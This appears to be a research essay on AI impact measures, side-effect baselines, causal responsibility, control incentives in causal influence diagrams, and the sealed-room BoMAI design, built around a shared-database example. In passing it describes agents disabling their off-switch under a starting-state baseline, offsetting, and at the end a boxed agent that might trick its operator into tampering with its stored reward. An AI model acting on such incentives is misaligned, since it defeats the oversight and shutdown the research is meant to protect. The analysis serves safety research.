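Research on impact measures, which are penalties meant to discourage an agent from changing more of the world than its task requires, has examined baselines closely. The agent receives its task reward minus a multiple of the distance between the current state and a baseline state. The experiments therefore test incentives, but they also show which events count as the agent's effects under each baseline.

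The simplest baseline is the starting state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. Eaten sushi is a change from the starting state, so agents penalized for such changes took the dish away under two of the three distance measures tested. Agents with no penalty mostly left it alone. A footprint defined against this baseline would wrongly count the person's meal among the agent's effects.

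The second baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use a version in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. They imagine that the start signal passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it, so that "the AI stayed off" is an event with a definite probability. Because chance alone blocks the signal, this also works as an intervention. In the restaurant, the person would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing, so the meal is not part of the agent's footprint.

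Krakovna and colleagues found a different problem with this baseline. In another grid world, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase continues to count as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which they call offsetting. This is a serious flaw in a penalty, but it comes from penalizing the agent for its footprint, not from how the footprint is defined. The vase really is intact because of the agent, so a definition should count it as part of the agent's footprint.

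*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything the agent has already done. This avoids offsetting because rescuing the vase counts only once, at the step when it happens. But directly comparing the states immediately after acting and after doing nothing misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline.

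The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which simulates doing nothing from both states and compares the two futures. Turner and colleagues show what can go wrong without it. In their example, an agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, and a test reward gives 1 for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of γ, disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − γ). Waiting one step first is worth γ/(1 − γ), because the agent could still disable the switch on the second step. The difference is only 1, whereas a comparison with actually being shut down would give 250 at the discount factor used in their experiments, 0.996.

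They tested full versions of their method, with rollouts, in five small grid worlds. With stepwise inaction as the baseline, the agent behaved well in all five. With inaction throughout, it failed only the offsetting test. With the starting state, it disabled its off-switch and stopped a moving pallet it should have left alone.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a gap that rollouts still leave. An agent must open a door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase. The rollout attributes the broken vase to opening the door, whether or not the agent closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further effect and the agent has no incentive to close it. A baseline of inaction throughout does give the agent that incentive,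 because the vase would have stayed intact if the agent had never acted.

The fourth baseline is a default policy, which Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method runs from the beginning of the task. The default doesn't have to be doing nothing, which helps when doing nothing would have drastic effects. Their 2018 paper gives the example of an agent driving along a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing leads to a crash, so a stepwise comparison attributes no harm to spilling coffee in the car. A better default would be to follow the road. They intend the default to represent what would ordinarily happen, not what would be safe or effective, and they leave open how to choose it.

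### The database under each baseline

To see how the baselines differ, suppose other software keeps adding records to the shared table, making it messier even if run 1 does nothing. Run 2 would have earned 0.6 if it had started when run 1 did. By the time it does start, it earns 0.5 if run 1 has left the table alone and 0.9 if run 1 has rebuilt it. To rebuild the table, run 1 takes the old one offline and then installs the new one. If run 1 stopped between these two steps, run 2 would find no table and earn 0.

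| Baseline | Run 2's reward under the baseline | Effect of rebuilding | Effect of leaving the table alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Inaction throughout | 0.5 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Inaction at this step | 0.5, then 0 | −0.5, then +0.9 | 0 |
| Default: report only | 0.5 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Default: report and rebuild | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 |

If we use the starting state as the baseline, we attribute to run 1 a loss of 0.1 that other software caused. Of the baselines here, it is the only one we can reject outright when many programs edit the state.

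The stepwise effects add up to +0.4, the same as the effect relative to inaction throughout. To see why, let W(t) be run 2's expected reward if run 1 does nothing after step t. With a rollout, the effect of step t is W(t) − W(t − 1), so the effects of all T steps sum to W(T) − W(0), which is the effect relative to inaction throughout. If one adds the absolute values of the effects instead, the rebuild's total is 1.4 and the two measures no longer agree.

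Undoing one's own work makes the difference plain. Suppose run 1 takes the old table offline, changes its mind and puts it back. Relative to inaction throughout, run 2's result is unaffected. Relative to stepwise inaction, the first step has an effect of −0.5 and the second has an effect of +0.5, so run 2's result is in the footprint of each step but not of the run. Both verdicts are right about different objects. An auditor who wants to know which command endangered run 2 needs the steps, while a designer drawing a boundary around the whole run needs the total. (If a third run looked for the table while it was offline, its failure belongs to run 1's footprint even though the table came back.)

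Turner and colleagues interpret stepwise inaction as assuming that the rest of the world keeps adjusting to what the agent does. This is often true of shared databases. Once other agents have rewritten their queries for a new table, putting the old one back would break those queries. A designer who compares against inaction throughout therefore has to include all the relevant variables, not just the table.

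Inaction throughout removes the report as well as the rebuild, so it cannot isolate the decision to rebuild. If run 2 also reads the report, the comparison mixes the two effects. Inaction also leaves run 1 with no reward of its own to compare. With "report only" as the default policy, only the rebuild varies, and the comparison includes the 0.1 reward that run 1 loses by rebuilding. A default policy is therefore the best fit for determining whether run 2's result should be attributed to run 1's choice.

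The drawback is that the answer depends on a convention about what is routine. If rebuilding is routine, the last row of the table applies, so rebuilding has no effect on run 2 and not rebuilding has an effect of −0.4. This seems reasonable for an agent whose job includes maintenance, but two companies with different routines would assign different footprints to the same behaviour.

### Effects on what remains possible

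So far, the comparison has used what run 2 actually earns. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 measure, relative reachability, uses what the agent could still bring about. Let R(x; s) be how easily the agent can reach state s from state x, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the current state is x and the baseline state is x′, the measure is the average loss of reachability over all states s:

average of max( R(x′; s) − R(x; s), 0 )

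This measure depends on how much becomes unreachable. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

Turner and colleagues' attainable utility replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward of type i that the agent could collect after taking action a in state s, counting later rewards at a discount. The penalty is

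Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing) |

before scaling. They generated the auxiliary rewards at random and found that as few as five could be enough to prevent side effects in their grid worlds. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve others.

Applying this approach to a database can reveal trade-offs that don't show up in run 2's reward. Suppose the rebuild raises the best attainable score on reporting tasks from 0.5 to 0.9 but lowers it on audits from 0.8 to 0.3, because audits rely on the original order of the records. The absolute changes add up to 0.9 and the losses alone to 0.5, and the audit loss counts even if nobody has scheduled an audit.

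The same feature makes these measures doubtful as boundaries for an episode. If a backup lets the agent restore the old table, the rebuild makes nothing permanently unreachable, so relative reachability without a discount for time would score it 0. But run 2 will still read the rebuilt table before anybody restores the old one. These measures also concern what one agent could do at its best, which makes them better suited to finding lost options, whereas the footprint concerns what other runs will do.

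### When another run would have rebuilt the table

Suppose a maintenance run was due to rebuild the table before run 2 started. If run 1 had left the table alone, run 2 would still have earned 0.9. The simple comparison shows no difference, so run 2's result falls outside run 1's footprint, even though run 2 used the table that run 1 built.

The same problem arises with harmful edits. If two other runs each delete a backup copy that run 2 needs, and either deletion is enough to make run 2 fail, then run 2 would still have failed had only one of them made its deletion. The failure would therefore be in no run's footprint.

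Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, give a definition of actual causation for cases like these. One of their examples has two arsonists who drop matches in a dry forest, where either match would burn the whole forest down. The definition has three conditions for an event X to be an actual cause of an outcome:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. One can set some of the variables outside the process that links X to the outcome to chosen values, such that (a) without X the outcome would not occur, and (b) with X it still occurs, even if one applies only some of those settings or returns any variables in the linking process to their actual values.
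3. No smaller part of X would satisfy the first two conditions.

Suppose two runs each install a rebuilt table, either of which is enough for run 2 to earn 0.9, and run 2 does earn 0.9. If one of them had not installed its table, run 2 would earn 0.9 with the other's table and 0.5 without it. Installing that other table is a single event, so no smaller part of it could make the same difference. It is therefore an actual cause of run 2's result under the definition in *Causes and Explanations*, and by the same argument so is the first installation. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) revises that definition.

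Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this yes-or-no verdict into a degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

An event's responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables one must change before the outcome depends on the event. A lone writer has k = 0 and responsibility 1. With two redundant writers, one must remove the other writer, so k = 1 and each has responsibility 1/2. With three, k = 2 and each has responsibility 1/3.

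These numbers are not shares of the credit. If run 2 needed edits from all three writers, each would have responsibility 1, because removing any one of them would change the result. Chockler and Halpern show the same thing with votes. In an 11–0 election, each voter has responsibility 1/6 for the victory, because five others must switch before that voter's own vote becomes decisive. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has responsibility 1.

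The maintenance run is harder because it never rebuilt anything. It would have found the table in good order and moved on. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. If the model has separate variables for throwing and hitting, Billy's throw is not a cause of the bottle breaking. Suzy's responsibility is 1 if one may hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. But if Billy is perfectly accurate, his rock would have hit it had Suzy not thrown. If one rules out as unreasonable the case in which Suzy does not throw and Billy throws but misses, her responsibility falls to 1/2. Similarly, run 1's responsibility for the table is 1 if one allows a history in which run 1 does nothing and the scheduled maintenance fails to happen, and 1/2 if one does not.

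Halpern and Pearl accept that such verdicts depend on the model and consider this an advantage, because the dispute is then about which model represents the situation better. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) concludes that judgments of actual causation are subjective in this sense. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that takes into account how normal or typical events are. This could help with scheduled maintenance if logs show how often the maintenance fails. A designer who uses actual causation to bound an episode still has to write down the variables and permitted histories in advance, or people will argue about them after every incident.

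An agent often cannot know what other runs are about to do. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame accounts for this uncertainty by averaging the agent's responsibility over the situations it considered possible before it acted. Suppose run 1 assigns probability 0.5 to being the only writer, 0.3 to there being one redundant writer and 0.2 to there being two. Its degree of blame for the result is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.72. Despite the name, the formula applies equally to good results. Chockler and Halpern also stress that these measures do not settle moral responsibility, which depends on intentions and alternatives too.

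The simple comparison is still the right one for some purposes. If the maintenance run will rebuild the table anyway, run 1 loses 0.1 reward by rebuilding it and nobody gains, so pooling the two runs' rewards would rightly discourage the duplicate work. Halpern and Pearl describe their definition as retrospective, for use when all the relevant facts are known. That definition suits an investigation into who deleted the backup, but a designer choosing what future runs should optimize mostly needs expected differences.

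One can also apply the simple comparison to a group of runs. If both runs had left the backup alone, run 2 would have succeeded, so its failure belongs to the joint footprint of the two deletions. Someone has to choose the group. The group comparison also covers a risk that Armstrong and Levinstein mention, that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but describe this as a patch.

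### Does everything later fall inside the footprint?

The main objection to a counterfactual footprint is that it has no natural boundary. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that everything an AI does or fails to do rearranges particles, and that the differences compound over time. Chaotic processes such as the weather can amplify them into important events. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who chooses Alice over Bob partly because of the apricots, and the election is so close that this vote makes Alice the winner. An agent's blank line could similarly change run 2's wording, then the name of a file, then which file run 3 opens first.

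The objection succeeds against the footprint by value, because after enough runs almost every detailed record would differ from what it would otherwise have been. Armstrong and Levinstein reply by asking what one could have predicted beforehand. If apricots were as likely to help Bob as Alice, the breakfast barely changes the probabilities. Similarly, the blank line doesn't count as part of the footprint if it makes success no more or less likely, averaged over the requests that run 2 might receive.

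This reply depends on what the agent can predict. An agent with a copy of run 2's model and its exact request could try thousands of harmless-looking edits and keep one that makes run 2 succeed. The chosen edit changes the probability of success for that request, so the comparison must use the distribution for that request, not the average over all requests. Wording can have a real effect, as in the MONA experiments, where loan summaries conveyed an applicant's nationality through tone.

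Databases raise a further problem because they are built to preserve the traces of small causes, which air currents blur until nobody can detect them. If a database's log records that run 1 edited a row, the probability of finding that entry is 1 with the edit and 0 without it for as long as the log exists. Switching from values to probabilities therefore doesn't remove the entry, so one has to leave it off the list of variables. Armstrong and Levinstein face the same difficulty with an AI's own electricity consumption, which directly shows whether the AI is on. They exclude it but would allow the whole county's consumption, where the AI's share is probably too small to distinguish from the noise.

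"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" proposes grouping possible worlds by the values of millions or even billions of varied measurements, so that a powerful AI could not make sweeping changes without altering some of them. The AI's impact is the largest difference that turning it on makes to the probability of any group. For shared state, a more modest list might include whether later runs succeed, which permissions exist, how much storage is free and whether backups can be restored. A short list makes the footprint manageable, but an agent could have large effects on whatever the list omits.

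Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest measuring how hard an AI's influence is to detect. Their measure is the fraction of future records, sampled at random, needed before the evidence favours "on" over "off", or the reverse, by an expected factor of more than ten. A rebuilt table that has affected hundreds of runs would show up in a small sample, but a single log entry would be hard to find. This measure can take exact records into account without letting each one extend the footprint.

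Thresholds exclude effects that are real but tiny. They do not stop effects from spreading, and an effect that grows will eventually cross any threshold, as it should. If a small error in a shared configuration file leads to a failure fifty runs later, and the failure was predictable from the error, the failure belongs in the footprint.

Discounting would exclude distant effects from the footprint, whatever their size. Krakovna and colleagues discount their inaction rollouts, giving the comparison k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γ^k. If each later run counts as one step, γ is 0.99, and an edit lowers the chance of success by 0.4 in every run from the k-th onwards, the discounted effect is 0.4 × 0.99^k. This is 0.36 at k = 10, 0.15 at k = 100, and below 0.05 from k = 207. With a threshold of ε = 0.05, an edit that starts breaking the database after 300 runs would fall outside the footprint,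 however certain and severe the damage. Discounting may be sensible when predictions get worse with distance, but using it to set the footprint's boundary brings back the time limit that the footprint was meant to replace.

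## Which downstream state the agent has a reason to control

A footprint spreads because it includes every change an action causes, even those that don't affect what the agent is optimizing. A narrower boundary would include only the state through which run 1's action can affect run 1's own score.

### Influence diagrams and control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams to work out which variables an agent has a reason to control. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. The agent sets the decision nodes and tries to maximize the sum of the utility nodes. All other nodes are structure nodes. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe before it decides. Unlike the other nodes, a decision has no rule for computing it until the agent picks one, which is called its policy.

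Here is the database example when a grader scores run 1 only on its report. Square brackets mark the decision and angle brackets the utility:

```
[A1] ──→ report ──→ <R1>
  │
  └──→ table ──→ run 2's choice ──→ R2 ──→ archive
```

Rebuilding the table takes effort away from the report, so A1 affects R1 through the report. The archive keeps an unscored copy of run 2's results.

To find out whether the agent has a reason to control a variable X, start from its best policy. Then suppose that X behaves as if the agent had chosen some other action d, while everything else responds to what the agent really chose. If this changes the expected utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, for every optimal policy,

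E[ U, with X as it would be under d | o ] ≠ E[ U | o ]

where U is the sum of the utilities and o is what the agent observes.

Suppose, for example, that the rewards of both runs count. Rebuilding is then optimal and yields 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6. Now let run 1 do the work of rebuilding, so that its report still suffers, but give run 2 the old table. The total falls to 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. The difference of 0.4 comes entirely through the table, so run 1 has an instrumental control incentive on it. (Choosing the plain action would give 1.3, because that also improves the report. The definition separates the two effects.)

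An earlier concept, the intervention incentive, was broader. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) says that an agent has an intervention incentive on X if it could obtain more utility by controlling X at will. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objects that this includes events the agent cannot bring about. With pooled rewards, for instance, run 1 would benefit if run 2 received easier requests, but run 1 cannot affect which requests arrive. The newer concept excludes the requests because it counts only the decision's actual influence on X.

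### A path makes the incentive possible

The main theorem in *Agent Incentives* replaces this calculation with a check of the arrows. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path of the form

decision ⇢ X ⇢ utility

where each ⇢ stands for any number of arrows in a row.

One direction of the proof is short. If no path leads from the decision to X, X takes the same value under every action, so replacing it with its value under d changes nothing. If no path leads from X to a utility, changing X leaves every utility unchanged.

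For the other direction, Everitt and colleagues construct a case where the incentive exists. The agent chooses 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0, every later variable on the path copies that 0 and the utility is 0.

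This construction shows why "admits" is weaker than "has". A diagram admits the incentive if at least one set of rules that fits the arrows would produce it, but the actual rules may be different. If the rebuilt table is no better than the old one, run 2 earns 0.5 either way, so run 1 has no incentive even though the path is still there.

The definition also compares only expected values. If rebuilding the table replaced a guaranteed R2 of 0.5 with an even chance of 0 or 1, run 1 would have no incentive to control the table, although R2 would still belong to the footprint because its distribution would have changed. The definition applies to one observation at a time, so run 1 may have the incentive when it sees a disorganized table but not when the table is already well organized.

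Everitt and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that the graph can overestimate incentives. They cite Meek's result that almost all probability distributions produce the effects a graph permits, and suggest it could probably be adapted to incentives. Meek's result is less reassuring for software, where a file permission can make an effect exactly zero.

### Four ways to score run 1

If the grader looks only at the report, no path leads from the table to R1, so run 1 has no instrumental control incentive on the table, on run 2's choice or on R2. Run 1 can still change the table in ways that harm run 2. If the quickest way to write the report is to sort the shared table into an order that breaks run 2's queries, every optimal policy will sort it. *Agent Incentives* explicitly excludes such side effects from its definition of an instrumental control incentive, even when all optimal policies produce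 them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, likewise warn that agents trained to have no such incentive can still cause side effects.

Next, suppose the grader waits until run 2 has used the table and then sets run 1's score to R1 + w·R2. A path now leads from the table through run 2's choice and R2 to the score, so the diagram admits the incentive on all three. The delay alone makes no difference, because the first diagram still applies if the grader waits six weeks and then reads only the report.

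Run 1 can have the incentive and still not act on it. If w is 0.1, writing only the report scores 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85 and rebuilding scores 0.7 + 0.09 = 0.79, so run 1 leaves the table alone. But if run 1 wrote only the report and the table were rebuilt anyway, the score would rise to 0.8 + 0.09 = 0.89. Run 1 therefore has the incentive for any w above 0, because it would benefit from a rebuilt table, but that benefit exceeds the 0.1 it loses by rebuilding only when w is above 0.25.

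Delayed scores can also reward influence that nobody intended. Everitt and colleagues discuss a question-answering system that earns a reward if its answer turns out to be correct. Because people read the answer, it can change the events that determine the score. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and make the prediction come true. The same could happen with an agent that writes forecasts into a shared planning document. If it predicts that a project will stall, colleagues may move their work elsewhere and cause the stall.

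With pooled rewards, R2 is one of run 1's utilities. In variant B, where a nightly script turns the table into output, there is only one decision, so the theorem applies directly. In variant A, run 2 also makes a decision, so its policy must be fixed before the theorem applies. Run 2's choice then becomes an ordinary structure node on the path from run 1's action to R2. The diagram admits an incentive on that choice as well as on the table, so run 1 may have a reason to influence how run 2 decides, beyond giving it better data.

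In the fourth arrangement, which is harder to draw, each run is scored on its own reward, but both follow one policy that training updates. If the decision is run 1's single action and the utility is R1, the diagram matches the first one and admits no incentive on the table. But *Agent Incentives* also allows the decision to be the choice of a policy. If the decision is the shared policy and the utilities are both runs' rewards, the diagram has a path from the policy through A1 and the table to R2.

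| Scoring of run 1 | Path from the table to a utility | Downstream nodes on a path to a utility |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | None | report, R1 |
| Later, partly on run 2's result | table → run 2's choice → R2 → score | report, table, run 2's choice, R2, score |
| Pooled rewards | table → run 2's choice → R2 | report, R1, table, run 2's choice, R2 |
| Own reward, shared policy | Depends on which decision we draw | As in the first row or the third |

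Which drawing fits the last row depends on how training turns rewards into updates. The earlier experiments and algebra showed that plain policy gradients on each run's own reward behave as in the first drawing, while an outer loop that selects whole learners can behave as in the second.

### An episode bounded by incentives

The theorem suggests a boundary for an episode:

Episode(D) = the decision D, its utilities, and every X with D ⇢ X ⇢ utility

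This is an inference from Everitt and colleagues' theorem about incentives. They do not propose the theorem as a definition of an episode.

This boundary leaves out much of what lies downstream of the action. Apart from the decision itself and any utilities the decision cannot affect, it contains only downstream nodes. In the first diagram, six nodes are downstream of A1, but only the report and R1 are on a path to the utility. Pooling the rewards adds the table, run 2's choice and R2. The archive stays outside in both cases because no reward depends on it.

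This boundary avoids some of the footprint's problems. It needs no baseline or threshold, and it always contains the run's own reward. An exact log entry that nobody uses for scoring falls outside it, however long the log survives. The boundary also imposes no time limit, since it extends to the last utility that the decision can affect. But a broad objective makes the boundary broad. If an agent is scored on a company's annual profit, a large fraction of the company's shared files will lie on some path to that number.

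The more serious drawback is that the boundary can exclude harm. Suppose run 1 deletes a backup to free disk space for its report. The episode includes the free space, because it is on a path to R1, but excludes run 2's ability to recover its data, which is not on such a path, even if losing that ability is run 1's most important effect. An investigator therefore needs the footprint. The incentive boundary suits a designer who wants to know which parts of the shared state an agent might learn to manipulate during training, and who can change the objective if necessary.

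It is also close to the incentivized episode, which Carlsmith bases on the updates that training actually makes. The diagram uses utilities that somebody has written down, so it matches the incentivized episode only if training optimizes those utilities.

### Policy selection as part of the graph

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) adds the choice of a policy to the graph. It gives each variable a mechanism node, which represents the rule for how the variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of a decision is the policy. Arrows between mechanism nodes show which rules respond to changes in others. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

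In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It tries to go left or right, but because of ice it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that tries to go right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, the probability of finding the cheese this way falls to 0.3, and a mouse that learns of the change will go left instead. The graph has an arrow from the rule for placing the cheese to the mouse's policy because the policy responds to that rule.

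The timing of the change determines whether the agent can adapt to it. A pre-policy intervention comes before the agent settles on its policy, and a post-policy intervention comes after. When a system learns by repetition, a pre-policy intervention changes the rule in every round of training, while a post-policy intervention changes it in a single round, after learning has finished.

With pooled rewards, the database example has these arrows between events and between mechanisms:

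```
Events:       A1 ──→ table ──→ R2
Mechanisms:   rule for table ──→ policy for A1 ←── rule for R2
```

Suppose an engineer restores the old table before every run 2 throughout training. The plain action then gives the higher total, so the model learns to leave the table alone. If the engineer restores the table only once, after training, the model still rebuilds it. When training reinforces the actions in each run using only that run's reward, even restoring the table before every run 2 has no effect on the policy, and the arrow from the rule for the table disappears.

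Another test separates what the agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. Suppose the engineer fixes run 2's reward, R2, at 0.5 throughout training, whatever the table looks like. If the policy then stops responding to changes in the rule for the table, the table mattered only as a means to R2. R2 itself has no later effects on the score to cut, and the policy still responds to how R2 is computed, so R2 counts as a utility under this test.

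This kind of graph can show updates to a shared policy. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a learner that repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a reward. Its policy in round 2 depends on what it chose and earned in round 1. When they remove the events of round 1 from the graph, the path that ran through the first reward becomes a direct arrow from the reward rule to the round-2 policy. They then merge the two rounds, leaving one policy node and one reward rule. Setting the merged policy means setting the policy in both rounds, while observing it means observing the round-2 policy.

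For agents that share a database, the merged policy can be misleading, because one policy serves both the run that changes the table and the run that inherits it. Suppose rebuilding now brings the run that does it 0.2 if the table is disorganized but costs it 0.3 if the table is already in order. The model cannot tell which it faces, and each run learns only from its own reward. If an engineer restores a disorganized table before each run, training teaches the model always to rebuild. If the table persists from run 1 to run 2, and the policy rebuilds with probability p, the combined push towards rebuilding is proportional to

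0.2 + (0.2 − 0.5p) = 0.4 − 0.5p

which reaches zero at p = 0.8. The policy has responded to whether edits persist, but only because run 2 often inherits a rebuilt table. Neither run has gained anything from what it left behind. A response to the rule for the table is therefore not enough, in a shared policy, to show that earlier runs have a reason to influence later ones.

Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces. Similarly, a thermostat does not adapt if somebody turns the heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. For a deployed model with frozen parameters, the relevant diagram may therefore be the one that held during training. A model trained on pooled rewards may keep rebuilding tables for a company that never scores run 2. Language models are a partial exception, since a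 frozen model can sometimes change what it does when its prompt describes different consequences.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism nodes, and their method finds an agent in only one version. Repeated training partly answers this objection for the database, where we can count a rule as a mechanism if it stays fixed within a run and training can respond to it. But this is the modeller's convention, and the paper is right that the causal structure does not supply it.

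### Drawing the right graph

The theorem assumes a known causal graph, which logs alone may not reveal. If run 1's action always determines the table's state, two graphs fit the same logs. In one, the action affects R2 through the table, and in the other it affects the table and R2 separately. With pooled rewards, only the first graph admits an incentive to control the table. Finding out which graph is right requires changing the table directly.

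The boundary also depends on how finely we divide the state into nodes. If the report is a row in the database and we draw the whole database as a single node, that node lies on a path to R1 and falls inside the episode. Separate nodes for the report row and the shared table would keep the table out. If we instead omit the table and draw an arrow directly from A1 to R2, pooled rewards still put R2 inside the boundary, but we can no longer tell from the boundary that run 1 may have a reason to change the table.

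Even the labels depend on which variables the graph includes. Kenton and colleagues note that if a model omits a utility but includes its parents, their method will label the parents as utilities. So if a designer tracks the table but not run 2's result, an agent that maintains the table for run 2's benefit will appear to value a tidy table for its own sake, and its episode will seem to end at the table.

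Connections that depend on earlier events are also hard to represent in a causal influence diagram. For example, run 2 might read the table only if run 1 lists it in an index. The diagram can include an arrow for every file that run 2 might read, but then the boundary may include many files that run 2 never opens.

A subtler failure occurs when the rule that determines a utility changes in response to the world. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, not for the clicks it gets. The diagram then shows no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the user model comes from. If engineers train it on past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the model. The model then scores recommendations differently, which changes the policy the recommender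 learns. They conclude that one can rely on the path criterion only when no mechanism other than a policy has an incoming arrow from another mechanism.

The same could happen with a reviewer who approves run 1's edits before run 2 begins. Run 1's diagram has no path from the table to the approval, so it admits no incentive for run 1 to control the table. But if the reviewer learns from run 2's past results, changing how run 2 uses the table eventually changes which edits the reviewer approves, and so what run 1 learns to do. Run 1 and the reviewer together then move the table towards whatever helps run 2.

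Actor-critic learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts their reward, raises a similar problem. Christiano questioned the diagrams because one that seems reasonable treats only the critic as an agent and shows no incentive to influence the state or the reward, although the whole system plainly tries to influence both. Kenton and colleagues reply that the correct detailed diagram has two agents, which the single-agent criterion cannot handle. They add that a coarser diagram, which treats the pair as one agent, does show the incentive. For the database, this suggests drawing run 1 and its reviewer as one agent whenever they learn from each other.

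### When later policies change

Applying a theorem about one decision to a longer task requires specifying how the later decisions will be made. The 2022 paper by Farquhar and colleagues assumes, at each step, that they will follow the policy the agent currently expects to use in future. In a shared database, other agents often make the later decisions, and their policies can change without any notice reaching run 1.

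*Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) analyses this situation from the point of view of one focal agent. As long as the other agents' policies stay fixed within an episode, one can average over their actions and treat them as part of the focal agent's environment. Each of the focal agent's policies then produces the same trajectories with the same probabilities, and has the same expected return, in this single-agent problem as in the original multi-agent one. When the other agents update their policies between episodes, the focal agent's environment changes, even if the rules of the shared world stay the same. Malenfant describes this as a movement of the boundary between agent and world.

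Suppose run 2 uses a rebuilt table 80% of the time, earning 0.9, and otherwise fetches its data elsewhere, earning 0.5. Its expected reward is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 after a rebuild and 0.5 without one. With pooled rewards, run 1 gains 0.32 − 0.1 = 0.22 by rebuilding. If an update then makes run 2 always fetch its data elsewhere, rebuilding only lowers the pooled reward by 0.1. Run 1 no longer has an incentive to control the table, even though its own policy, the database and the scoring are unchanged.

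A designer who uses the incentive boundary therefore has to record which versions of the other agents the boundary assumes, and recheck it when those agents change. Slower updates should make rechecking less urgent. Malenfant proves that, under certain conditions, a pattern common to most of the focal agent's successful trajectories survives for at least a number of episodes inversely proportional to the other agents' learning rate. That guarantee covers patterns of behaviour, but an incentive can still disappear after one update if that update stops run 2 from reading the table.

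## Sealing the environment so that influence cannot return before the reward

Which state an agent has a reason to control depends on the paths from its action to its reward. A designer can cut some of these paths by keeping the agent's changes from reaching the rest of the world until it has collected its reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) proposed such a design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*.

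### The sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no outside connection, and no information can leave the room while the door is closed. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, which locks the door again.

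Cohen and colleagues argue in four steps that such an agent gains nothing from power over the outside world:

1. The agent chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode.
4. Affecting the outside world therefore does not help the agent get more reward in that episode.

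The causal graph looks roughly like this:

```
action ──→ room ──→ reward in this episode
            │
            │  (door opens)
            ↓
      outside world ──→ room in next episode ──→ later rewards
```

No path leads from the outside world back to this episode's reward, so by the graphical criterion for incentives, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the outside world. The operator is included because some tasks, such as constructing a good argument, need a human to score them, not as a safety measure.

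### From the diagram to a proof

The diagram describes the real environment, but the agent acts on its beliefs about that environment. BoMAI has to learn a world-model, a program that predicts observations and rewards from actions. Cohen and colleagues point out that when the door opens, the rewards are only "set in silicon", meaning they are stored in computer memory that can still be changed. The agent might come to believe that the number in memory is what counts. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes this number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits all past rewards as well as the truth does, so experience alone would not correct it.

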